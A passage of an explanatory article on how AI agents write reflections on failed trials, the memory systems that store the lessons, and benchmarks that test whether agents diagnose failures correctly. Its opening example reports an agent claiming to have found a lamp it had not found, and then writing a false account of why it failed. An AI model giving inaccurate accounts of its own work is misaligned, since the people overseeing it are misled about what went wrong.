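# AI agents' written reflections on failed experiments: how they are made, whether their lessons transfer, and how to check them

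## What a written reflection is and what it is supposed to do

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step it issues a command, runs code or calls a tool, then uses the result to choose its next step. Agents often fail, so developers commonly have them write a short note about what went wrong, called a reflection, and read it before trying again. Developers use reflections with agents that do simulated household chores, shop on websites, write programs and run experiments.

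A trial is one complete attempt at a task or one run of an experiment. The record of a trial is everything the system saves from it: the agent's actions, the responses to them, code, settings, logs and measured results. Papers often call the sequence of steps a trajectory. The diagnosis is the cause the agent names in its reflection on a failed trial. The lesson is whatever part of the reflection the system keeps to guide later trials. A verifier, which is a program or official scorer, determines whether a trial succeeded.

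*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from AlfWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent opened several drawers and then went to desk 1, where the simulator listed both a mug and a desk lamp. It took the mug and started looking for a lamp, although there was one on desk 1. It first tried to go to desk 1, but it was already there, so the simulator replied that nothing happened. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and wrote that it had found one. It tried twice to switch the lamp on, and the trial failed.

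The agent wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. On the second trial, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp, and succeeded.

The note seems to have worked, but its diagnosis does not fit the record. The agent had failed because it walked away from a desk with the lamp on it, not because it searched in the wrong order. The successful trial also took the mug first. The remark about where the lamp stood is probably what helped.

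### Why agents write reflections at all

In most of these systems, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed between trials, so a failure doesn't change the model. Once the environment resets, the agent can know about its last trial only through text in its prompt. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that retries on Monday the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday.

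The agent could in principle reread the whole record, which is also text, but its length is a problem. In the runs collected for *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents took 96 steps on average in one set of text games and 107 in a grid-navigation task, and each step adds a command and a response. The records of a few failures that long can overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Even when the records fit, Du notes, models recall material in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than material at either end.

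A record also shows only what happened, so the agent still has to work out what to do differently. Shinn and colleagues tested whether writing down that lesson helps on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared an agent that saw its most recent record with one that also wrote a reflection. The agent that wrote a reflection scored 8 percentage points higher.

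### The Reflexion loop

Much of the later work starts from the loop that Shinn and colleagues described in 2023. It has five steps.

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task and produces a record, *τ<sub>t</sub>*, where *t* is the number of the trial.
2. The evaluator scores the record, *r<sub>t</sub>* = *M<sub>e</sub>*(*τ<sub>t</sub>*). Often the score is only pass or fail.
3. A self-reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection, *sr<sub>t</sub>*.
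4. The system appends *sr<sub>t</sub>* to the memory, which holds a fixed maximum number of reflections, usually one to three.
5. The environment resets, and the actor begins trial *t* + 1 with the stored reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator passes a trial or the attempts run out. It never changes the model's weights, which is why the paper calls the method "verbal" reinforcement.

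The evaluator differed between tasks. On HotPotQA, it checked for an exact match with the right answer. In AlfWorld, one version was a simple rule that made the agent stop and reflect if it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests of its own and ran its code against them.

The best-known result, now dated, is on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Reflexion solved 91.0% of them, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4's score comes from a single sample of code per problem, whereas Reflexion could test its code and rewrite it. The 11-point difference therefore combines the effects of the tests, the extra attempts and the reflections.

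Shinn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of written reflection from that of testing and rewriting, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests and rewriting without written reflection left the score at 60%, while adding both (the full Reflexion method) raised it to 68%. This suggests that reflection helped, although the difference is only four problems. Reflection without tests scored 52%, worse than GPT-4 alone, because the agent could not tell when its code was already right and made harmful changes to it. Unreliable tests also hurt. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

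The loop is still in use. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) applies it to two-dimensional physics puzzles, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing a reflection of at most five sentences between the first and second trials. Later memory designs mostly change what the system stores and how it retrieves it.

### Recovery and transfer

A lesson can lead to recovery, which is success on a retry of the task that produced it, or to transfer, which is improvement on other tasks. Experimenters measure transfer on held-out tasks, which they keep apart from the ones the agent learns from. The lesson "The lamp is on desk 1" is very useful for recovery but doesn't help in another room, where the lamp may be on a shelf. "Read the whole list of objects before leaving a place" might help with both recovery and transfer.

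Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured both how well an agent's stored lessons help it repair failures and how well they transfer to new tasks. After each update to the lessons, the agent retried the failed tasks once, from the start. At successive checkpoints, the researchers also froze the lessons and ran the agent on tasks it had never seen. An agent can recover failed tasks while getting worse at new ones. With one of the methods tested, the model Qwen3.5-27B recovered more of its failed AlfWorld tasks than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B did, but its score on new tasks still declined.

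Someone fixing a single stubborn bug may care only about recovery, but recovery is not enough for an agent that is supposed to get better at its job or carry what it learned in one research project into the next.

### Four conditions for a reliable reflection

A reflection is reliable if its diagnosis is correct, the lesson follows from the diagnosis, the lesson states the conditions under which it is true, and later trials improve because of the lesson. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

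In the mug and lamp example, the diagnosis was wrong but the rest of the reflection was more or less sound. The lesson (find the lamp first, on desk 1) follows from the agent's account of the failure and concerns only that room. It very likely helped, since the agent began the second trial by walking to desk 1, whereas it had begun the first with the drawers. But a developer who relied on the agent's false account to understand why it fails would look in the wrong place. Wrong diagnoses are common. On the test by Huang and colleagues, in which a model must notice a failure, find the steps where it happened and name its cause, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each got everything right on fewer than 30% of runs.

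Suppose the agent had correctly written that it failed because it overlooked the lamp in the list of things on desk 1. The lesson that follows is to read such lists to the end. If the agent instead stores "in this room, start at desk 1 and skip the drawers", the lesson is true, properly limited, and likely to help the retry by saving steps. But it doesn't address the agent's failure to read the whole list, and the agent may well make that mistake again elsewhere.

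When an agent turns an observation into a rule, it tends to drop the conditions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "go back before a new search", which turned into "always go back from a results page". The broader rule can still help on a retry if that task calls for a new search, but it does harm on a later task where the right product is already on the page. Du points out that such errors can prevent their own correction. An agent that concludes that a service always returns errors with a certain setting will stop using that setting, and so will never see the evidence that it was wrong.

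An agent can hold a sound lesson whose content does nothing to improve its later results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with stored lessons. In one experiment, the agent worked on websites with short distilled lessons as its only memory. When the experimenters removed the lessons, success fell on all four groups of tasks. When they instead replaced them with lessons about something unrelated, or with strings of meaningless symbols, success barely changed. Much of the benefit apparently came from having a block of text in memory, and little of it from what the text said.

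An agent can also act on a correct lesson and fail for some other reason. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, found a similar pattern when they fed error messages back to agents within a single trial. On spreadsheet tasks, Qwen3.5-9B fixed about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook, as one repair rarely corrected the whole sheet.

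### Why a better retry score is weak evidence

In the second trial with the mug, the agent had a note, but it also had another chance to succeed. A language model's output usually varies from run to run, so an agent that starts over from the same point may take a different path and succeed by luck. Some scoring rules don't separate the effect of the note from the effect of the extra try. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, for example, the Reflexion agent gets credit if either of its two trials succeeds.

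The remedy is to give a second agent the same number of trials but no notes. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three smaller current models on two benchmarks, MiniWoB (short web-browser tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). The agents with and without notes shared the same first trial, and each had up to six trials in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

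| Benchmark and model | Retry without notes | Retry with Reflexion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Reflexion does better in four settings and worse in two. The 16-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval is 8 to 25 points). The losses are small, the larger being four shopping tasks in a hundred, and I would not conclude much from them.

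The HotPotQA results from Bai and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper. Shinn and colleagues had reported that, without reflection, the agent never solved a question on a later trial that it had missed on the first. When Bai and colleagues ran 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini, retries without reflections raised the score from 36% to 50% over five trials, while retries with reflections ended at 49%. In AlfWorld the totals were also close (76.1% with reflections, 74.6% without), but the agent solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only without them. A single success after a reflection is therefore weak evidence that the reflection helped.

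Later results on HumanEval look similar. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran the benchmark with two versions of GPT-4. The April 2024 version solved 89.6% of the problems alone, 87.8% with Reflexion and 92.0% with up to five plain retries. For the June 2023 version, the figures were 86.5%, 80.2% and 88.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because the plain retries used example tests supplied with each problem, while Reflexion used tests the model wrote. Still, plain retries raised the score by more than two percentage points with both versions.

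There is good recent evidence that reflections can help stronger models. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, write solvers for large optimization problems by a prescribed method. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. One plain retry solved 67 of those, and one retry after a reflection solved 94, so the number of repairs due to the reflection itself is closer to 27 than to 94. This advantage depends on a strict scoring rule against claiming an optimal answer without proof. Without the rule, it shrinks to 8.

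Retries after a reflection also succeeded more often when the feedback was specific. When a judge had read the code and named the defect, the next attempt after a reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the feedback said only that the answer missed its target, it succeeded in 25 of 64. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same unproven claim in all ten of its plain attempts and corrected it on the first retry after a reflection. The retrying agent had both the reflection's advice, which drew on the judge's explanation, and its own earlier code, which was not available in the plain retries. Cheng and colleagues did not separate the effects of these, so the reflection may explain only part of the improvement.

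## How agents turn failed runs into stored lessons

The Reflexion loop keeps at most a few reflections and uses them only on the task that produced them. To apply lessons from a failure to other tasks or later projects, an agent needs a persistent store. The store's designers have to decide what the model reads when it writes a lesson, what form the lesson takes, which lessons to keep, and which ones the agent reads later.

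*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) store lessons for agents that do many short tasks, such as answering questions or using websites. Four designs from 2026 are for agents that run experiments. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for machine-learning competitions, and *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that goes from a research idea to a written paper. The agent in *VirtualMLE* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tunes models that recommend products. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReASearch, which improves prompts, programs and training code.

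| System | What the model reads | What it writes | What stays | What the agent reads later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExpeL | A failed and a successful attempt at one task, or a batch of successes | Changes to a shared list of rules, and votes on them | Rules with a count above zero | The whole list |
| ReasoningBank | One attempt and a model's verdict on it | Up to three short items | Everything | The items from the most similar past task |
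| MARS | A new solution and the best one so far, or a bug and its fix | A lesson about the change or the bug | Lessons that a reviewing model finds new | The 30 most recent |
| AutoResearchClaw | Repairs, decisions, feedback and checks from a whole run | A category, a severity and a remedy | Lessons whose weight falls with age | Relevant categories, highest weight first |
| VirtualMLE | Each trial, then the whole search | A note per trial, then a few general rules | Rules from finished searches | Those rules and the current notes |
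| ReASearch | The agent's own work so far | A plain text file | Whatever the agent leaves in the file | The whole file |

None of the six requires the agent to test a lesson before storing it, although some come closer than others.

### Voting on a shared list of rules

ExpeL begins with a set of training tasks. The agent attempts each one using the Reflexion loop, with up to three retries, and the system saves every attempt. GPT-4 then works through the saved attempts and builds one list of rules for the whole benchmark. At each step it reads the current list and some attempts, and replies with up to four operations:

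- ADD puts a new rule on the list with a count of 2.
- UPVOTE raises a rule's count by 1.
- EDIT rewrites a rule and also raises its count by 1.
- DOWNVOTE lowers a rule's count by 1.

The system deletes a rule when its count reaches 0. Zhao, Huang and colleagues added the counts because even a successful attempt can be clumsy and lead to a bad rule.

A vote is only the model's opinion after reading another record. The system never runs the agent with and without the rule to compare the results. A low count can also mean that a rule is redundant rather than wrong, because the instructions call for a downvote when a rule duplicates another. An edit counts as support, although the new wording may differ a lot from the wording that earned the earlier votes. Some duplicates still survive. In a published list of 13 rules for HotpotQA, rules 10 and 13 are both about keeping separate track of each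 entity's attributes when comparing several.

At test time, the agent reads the whole list of rules along with a few successful attempts at similar tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, this raised success on new HotpotQA questions from 28% to 39%, and on new AlfWorld chores from 40% to 59%. On HotpotQA, the rules alone reached 36%, compared with 31% for the examples alone. The examples helped more in AlfWorld, where they reached 55% alone and the rules 50%. Still, some of the AlfWorld rules were useful. One was to consider how people normally use an item when searching for it, since a pan, for example, is more likely to be on a stove burner than in a drawer. The agent with this rule found a pan in the first place it looked, while the agent without memory ran out of time searching for one.

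The rules also helped on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark that uses the same Wikipedia search tool as HotpotQA. The agent scored 63% without the rules and 70% after GPT-4 rewrote the HotpotQA rules using a few FEVER examples. When GPT-4 rewrote them without the examples, the agent scored 65%.

ExpeL's rule writer normally reads the records of the agent's attempts but not the reflections the agent wrote between them. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues also gave it those reflections in an ablation, success on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, close to the agent's success rate without memory. They suspect that false statements in the reflections misled the rule writer. GPT-3.5 wrote the reflections, and a current model would probably make fewer such errors, but the result is a good reason to write lessons from the records rather than from an earlier account of them.

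### Lessons from runs that a model has judged

ReasoningBank works without the training tasks, retries and verifier that ExpeL needs. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the agent attempts each one once, with no outside feedback on whether it succeeded. The model behind the agent also acts as a judge. It reads the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the page and the answer, and labels the run a success or a failure.

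The model's writing instructions depend on the label. After a success, the model explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it works out the cause and writes lessons or ways to prevent a repeat. In both cases it writes at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content, and they must be general enough to apply beyond the particular website or query. *ReasoningBank*, Yan and Lee's (2026) summary of the work for Google's research blog, gives the example of an agent learning from a failure to check which page it is on before trying to load more results, so that it doesn't get caught in endless scrolling.

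The system adds every item to the store and never merges or deletes any. For a new task, it finds the past task with the most similar wording and puts that task's items in the agent's prompt, with an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them. Adding items from more past tasks helped less. On 187 shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues measured 39.0% success without memory, 49.7% with the items from one past task, 46.0% with items from two, and 44.4% with items from four.

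Across 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in open-source software, the gains were 4.6 percentage points with Flash and 3.4 with Pro. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Lessons from failures account for a modest part of the improvement. On the 187 shopping tasks, an agent with lessons only from successes had a 46.5% success rate, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%, or six more tasks.

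The judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping runs, which is not very good for a yes-or-no question. When it labels a failed run a success, the model has to explain why that run worked. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much wrong labels matter by simulating judges with chosen error rates. The agent did about equally well with judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and best with a perfect one. They conclude that the design is robust to errors in judging.

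The simulation supports a narrower claim because its errors were random. A real judge probably repeats the same kind of mistake, such as passing any confident answer that matches what is on the page, which would fill the store with similar false lessons. The result may also mean that the model's explanations hardly matter, if it makes little difference whether they treat a run as a success or a failure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' finding that replacing an agent's lessons with irrelevant text had little effect on success also suggests this.

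The judge assesses only whether the run succeeded. If the stored lesson gives the wrong reason for a failure, no step in ReasoningBank would catch the error.

### Comparing a solution with the best so far

Machine-learning experiments usually produce a score, and it is hard to tell what changed it. MARS is an agent that works on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. It writes and runs a program that trains a model, then builds a tree of attempts by branching from its better programs.

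MARS writes a lesson about a working solution in two stages. One model reads the logs and lists plain findings, such as how the score changed during training. A second model compares the new solution with the best one so far and records the change it identifies as the cause of the difference in score, the effect of that change, and a general rule for later attempts. When a program crashes, MARS writes a separate debugging lesson from the faulty code, the error message and the fix. A reviewing model discards new lessons that repeat old ones. The agent keeps the 30 most recent lessons and must cite any it uses.

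The debugging lessons are better supported than the others, since the writer can see whether the fix worked. To explain a change in score, the writer has two whole programs and their scores. If the programs differ in the model, the image size and the learning rate, reading them cannot establish which difference mattered. Chen and colleagues liken the comparison to human researchers' ablation experiments, but MARS infers the cause by reading instead of changing one thing and running the program again.

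MARS's inferences may still be fairly good. After the experiments, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit all 3,611 lessons about solutions. It judged that 88.34% attributed the change in score to the right change in the code, which leaves about 420 lessons with a wrong cause. The researchers also checked 20 lessons by hand and found 18 correct, which is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 99%. Both checks were done by reading, so an auditor could accept a plausible explanation that another run would have refuted. MARS itself doesn't include the audit, so the wrong lessons stayed in use during the search.

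Some evidence suggests that the comparison helps. On the 22 competitions in the benchmark's easier "Lite" set, results dropped sharply when Chen and colleagues removed the memory, and were consistently worse than the full version's when lessons were written from the logs alone, without the comparison. The agent drew on an earlier lesson in 65.8% of its solutions. Of the lessons about solutions that it used, 63.0% came from a different branch of the tree. Readers can use the citations to trace a false lesson to the solutions built on it, though a citation doesn't show that the lesson changed the result.

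### Weighting lessons by age

MARS drops old lessons by keeping only the latest 30. AutoResearchClaw reduces their influence gradually. At the end of each research run, it draws lessons from its code repairs, from human feedback, from automatic checks on results and citations, and from its decisions to adjust an experiment or abandon a direction. Each lesson has a category, a severity between 0 and 1 and a recommended remedy. When a new run begins, the system looks up the relevant categories and ranks the lessons by a weight:

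*w* = *s* × exp(−ln 2 × *a* / *h*)

Here *s* is the severity, *a* is the lesson's age and *h* is the half-life of its weight, which is 30 days by default.

A 60-day-old lesson with severity 0.8 has aged two half-lives, so *w* = 0.8 × ½ × ½ = 0.2. It would rank below a lesson from today with severity 0.3. Even a lesson of maximum severity falls below a new one of severity 0.1 after about 100 days.

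The formula reduces a lesson's weight with age whether or not the lesson is true. This makes sense for some lessons, such as a workaround for a software bug that someone has since fixed. But "Never tune settings on the test data" also loses three quarters of its weight after two months, even though it is still true. A false lesson from yesterday with severity 0.8 keeps almost its full weight. The formula doesn't account for confidence in the diagnosis or for whether the lesson helped the last time an agent used it.

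Liu and colleagues write that recent failures strongly constrain the next runs while lessons from successful work fade. But under their formula, a lesson from a failure fades as fast as any other lesson of the same severity. The system checks the numbers in a finished paper against a register of measured results, but Liu and colleagues describe no similar check for the lessons.

### Summaries of many experiments

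A lesson from one run depends heavily on what happened in that run. VirtualMLE therefore writes at two levels. After each trial, the agent notes what it changed, whether the score improved and what probably explains the result. When the search on a dataset is over, it condenses the whole history into a short "Cognition Summary". After searches on Amazon reviews of pet supplies and beauty products, the summary had four rules, in essence:

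1. Recent purchases matter most, so predict from the end of the customer's history instead of averaging over it.
2. Encode how far apart purchases are in the sequence, and leave out their absolute positions.
3. Keep the model's internal width around 96 to 128, because wider models overfit on small datasets.
4. Use the same numerical representation of each product for input and output when data are sparse.

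Cao and colleagues then gave these rules to an agent tuning the same kind of model on baby products, a dataset the agent had not seen. It converged after 10 trials, instead of the 28 it needed without the rules. However, all three datasets come from the same collection of Amazon reviews, and a rule like the third one could easily fail on a much larger dataset.

The notes after each trial also improved the final result. On baby products, the full system scored 0.0321 on the standard measure of recommendation ranking. The score fell by about 5% without reflections and by about 9% without memory.

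In VirtualMLE, the next trial can test a diagnosis if the agent acts on it, though the system has no separate step for this. In the search on beauty products, widening the model barely improved the validation score, from 0.0712 to 0.0718. The agent concluded that width was no longer the bottleneck and that the remaining gains probably lay in other parts of the network. The next two trials changed those parts and produced the largest gains of that stage.

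The score instead fell, from 0.0746 to 0.0521, when the agent tried a model that reads a customer's history in both directions rather than only forwards. The agent reasoned that reading in both directions weakens the signal about which purchase comes next, and it stored a rule against such models, to be dropped only if later evidence contradicted it. The explanation is plausible, but the agent did not test it by trying similar models. As in Du's example of the avoided setting, the rule may also keep the agent from running the experiments that could correct it.

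ReASearch has the simplest store of the six. The agent keeps a text file of what worked, what did not and what to try next, and the system periodically prompts it to read or update the file. When the system replaces a long conversation with a summary, the file stays intact. In the training experiments, the system also puts the lessons in the prompt at every turn, along with the latest results. Li and colleagues credit this for much of ReASearch's lead over Claude Code, a general coding agent that had to decide for itself when to consult its notes. This is their interpretation, since they did not run a version without it.

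In a test without memory, the score fell from 52.0% to 49.3% on AIME, where the agent writes a prompt to help a weaker model with contest mathematics, and from 53.3% to 48.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it does the same for command-line tasks. It fell from 50.0% to 39.2% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the agent solves by writing programs. This test removed both the lessons and the tree of earlier candidates, so the loss of the lessons could account for only part of each drop.

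Li and colleagues also compared the plain format with more detailed instructions written for each kind of task. The plain format did about as well, and sometimes better by only about 1%. The detailed instructions could hurt performance because they encouraged rigid or noisy summaries.

In another test, the researchers passed the file from one run to a new run on the same task, training a small language model (NanoGPT). The first run had reached 0.969 bits per byte, where lower is better. The new agent used the file to update its starting program and began at 0.977 instead of about 0.998. That is close to the average final result of a ReASearch run, 0.976. Li and colleagues report only the new run's starting point, so it is unclear whether the lessons also improved its final result. Because the task was the same, settings copied from the first run could explain most of the head start.

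In ReASearch, the agent decides whether to test a lesson. In one robotics experiment, it considered a method that replays important experiences more often during training. It first timed the method's sampling step, found it 133 times slower than the ordinary one, and rejected the method, so the lesson it recorded rested on a direct measurement. On AIME, by contrast, the agent added mathematical hints to a prompt, which then scored 50.2% on the validation set, compared with 51.1% for the original prompt. It recorded a permanent lesson that such hints hurt on new problems, and spent the rest of the run removing them. The validation set had 45 problems, each attempted five times, so the lesson was based on a difference of two answers out of 225, which is very little evidence. The lesson may still have been right, and the agent's final prompt did well on the test set.

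### Testing a lesson before storing it

Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, point out that earlier methods keep a lesson based on how the run that produced it ended, without checking that the lesson helps. In their system, one agent invents practice tasks and another, the solver, attempts them. When the solver fails, a third model writes a lesson, and the solver starts over with the lesson in its prompt. The system stores the lesson only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row. If the solver fails again, the model revises the lesson, and after eight failures in total the system gives up on the task.

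On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, adding this loop raised success on the benchmark's own tasks from 54.5% to 59.0%. The standard errors are 2.8 and 1.4 points, so the gain is uncertain, and part of it may come from the revisions rather than the test. The loop also raised the cost of building the memory from $47 to $210.

Three successes in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the solver may have succeeded without the lesson. Suppose it succeeds on half its attempts regardless of the lesson, and has just failed once. Each new streak has a one-in-eight chance of reaching three, and the solver can start up to seven streaks before its eighth failure. The system then has a 1 − (7/8)<sup>7</sup>, or about 61%, chance of storing a useless lesson. If the solver succeeds on only a fifth of its attempts, the chance drops to about 5%. The test therefore works well on hard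 tasks but poorly on tasks the solver fails only occasionally. Even on hard tasks, it shows only that the lesson helps with that task. The lesson's diagnosis can still be wrong, as in the example of the mug and the lamp.

Edy and colleagues also compared several kinds of memory in the same setting. They built each from the same training tasks and gave it to the same agent. The table shows the percentage of new tasks the agent solved with each, averaged over five runs. The other two benchmarks are τ²-bench, which covers retail customer service, and AutomationBench, which covers business software.

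| Memory | AppWorld | τ²-bench | AutomationBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.3 | 57.5 | 31.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.0 | 64.0 | 19.1 |
| ExpeL | 59.0 | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Daedalus, with the same training tasks | 60.8 | 70.0 | 40.0 |

ReasoningBank's result on AutomationBench shows that a store of untested lessons can do real harm. But ExpeL doesn't test its rules either, and it did about as well as Daedalus on all three benchmarks. ExpeL may have avoided this harm because its rule writer can compare a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, while ReasoningBank's has to explain each attempt on its own. The comparison can't show whether this is the reason, because the designs differ in other ways and the researchers built each memory only once per benchmark.

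## How often the agent names the right cause

To reflect on a finished trial, an agent has to work out whether something went wrong, where in the record it went wrong, and why. If it picks the wrong steps, it will explain something that didn't cause the failure. It can also find the right steps and misread them. In the mug and lamp example, the agent knew it had failed but missed the step that caused the failure.

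Most tests of memory systems measure only whether later trials succeed. Huang and colleagues built BenchTrace to score the reflection itself. They collected 1,821 runs from several models and memory methods in six environments: text adventure games, household chores (AlfWorld), grid navigation, simulated science experiments, web shopping and travel planning for groups. When an agent stopped improving, a person pointed out its mistake so that it could get far enough to make new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each marked up to three core failures per run, meaning errors that made the run fail or lose many points. A human expert settled their disagreements.

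### Detecting, locating and explaining a failure

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 on these runs.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects that something went wrong | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Average overlap with the right steps (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Names the right type of failure, given the steps | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Describes the cause, given the steps (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
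| Gets the whole sequence right | under 30% | under 30% |

The high detection scores mean little, because the models only had to say whether the agent's performance had room for improvement, and every run in the dataset contains a failure. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In the text adventures, the prompt also gave the agent's final score and the maximum score. Both models did much worse on travel planning (60.4% and 66.0%), where agents usually completed most of the task and their errors were subtle.

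To locate the failure, the model named up to three ranges of steps. The overlap score is the number of steps that two ranges share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. If the failure spans steps 10 to 19, naming steps 12 to 21 scores 0.67 (8 shared steps out of 12 covered), and naming steps 14 to 23 scores 0.43 (6 out of 14). When Huang and colleagues checked the whole sequence, they required a score of at least 0.6.

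For the diagnosis, the model was told which steps contained the mistake. It chose a type of failure from a list, such as looping or ignoring an explicit warning, and described the mistake in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each description 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.75, which is fairly good, but in practice an agent has to find the steps itself. Wrong diagnoses still spoiled more reflections than wrong locations did.

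Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. The two annotating models often disagreed about the type of failure before the expert's review, with Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.23 in grid navigation to 0.64 in web shopping. The expert reviewed only failures that at least one model had marked as core, so a serious error that both underrated would be missing from the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded descriptions against answers it had helped to write, so its grading may favor descriptions like its own.

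### Newer models and longer records

Both of these models date from 2025. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 126 failed runs by teams of agents, asking each model to name the one decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 found the right step in 45.2% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated tests. These models clearly do better than random guessing, which is right 11.9% of the time, but they still miss about half of the mistakes. The researchers cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

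Finding the cause is harder in longer records. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks from coding to travel planning. The model has to find the root, defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that the agent never repaired. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow the root. In one run, the agent recorded the nightly price of lodging as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected an error in the food and activity budget but not the lodging price. A model that reads only the end of such a record would see a budget that had already been checked.

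On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact root in 17.0% when it read the whole record in one prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method raised this to 30.0%. It summarizes the record in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and rereads the original text of those steps. If one agent had instructed another, it also checks whether the instruction already contained the error. Kimi K3 had the highest score of any model, at 31.5%.

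Human annotators find this hard too. When two of them independently marked the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. This low agreement makes a score of 30% look less bad, although the models' scores aren't directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues measured them against labels that had gone through further review.

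*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is often no single right answer to what caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts writing code as a first step.

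In and colleagues therefore ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On runs averaging 8 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On runs averaging 33 steps, it scored 0.44, and a random ranking scored 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks, not the models, caused the poor results in earlier work.

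I think this is only partly right. The score drops a lot on the longer runs, which are still short by the standards of LongRCA Bench. A model that agrees with the experts may also share their mistakes, since the experts, like the auditors of MARS's lessons, only read the record. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by replaying successful runs up to a chosen step and then inserting an error, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make themselves.

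The disagreement among experts suggests that an agent's reflection may be just one of several plausible accounts, yet most memory systems store it as the only one. Rankings improved when In and colleagues combined models from different developers. On the longer runs, a mixture of three models, each run once, scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether a correct diagnosis changes behavior

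An agent that learns only from its failures, as in the experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, depends entirely on these diagnoses. The second half of BenchTrace examines whether a correct diagnosis helps an agent avoid the same type of mistake later.

The agent first learns from the record of a run that contains a particular mistake. It may then receive several more records without that type of mistake. Finally, it takes over a run just before the same type of mistake occurred and continues playing. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't make the mistake. Every agent takes over at the same point, so they all face the same situation. There are 3,564 test cases.

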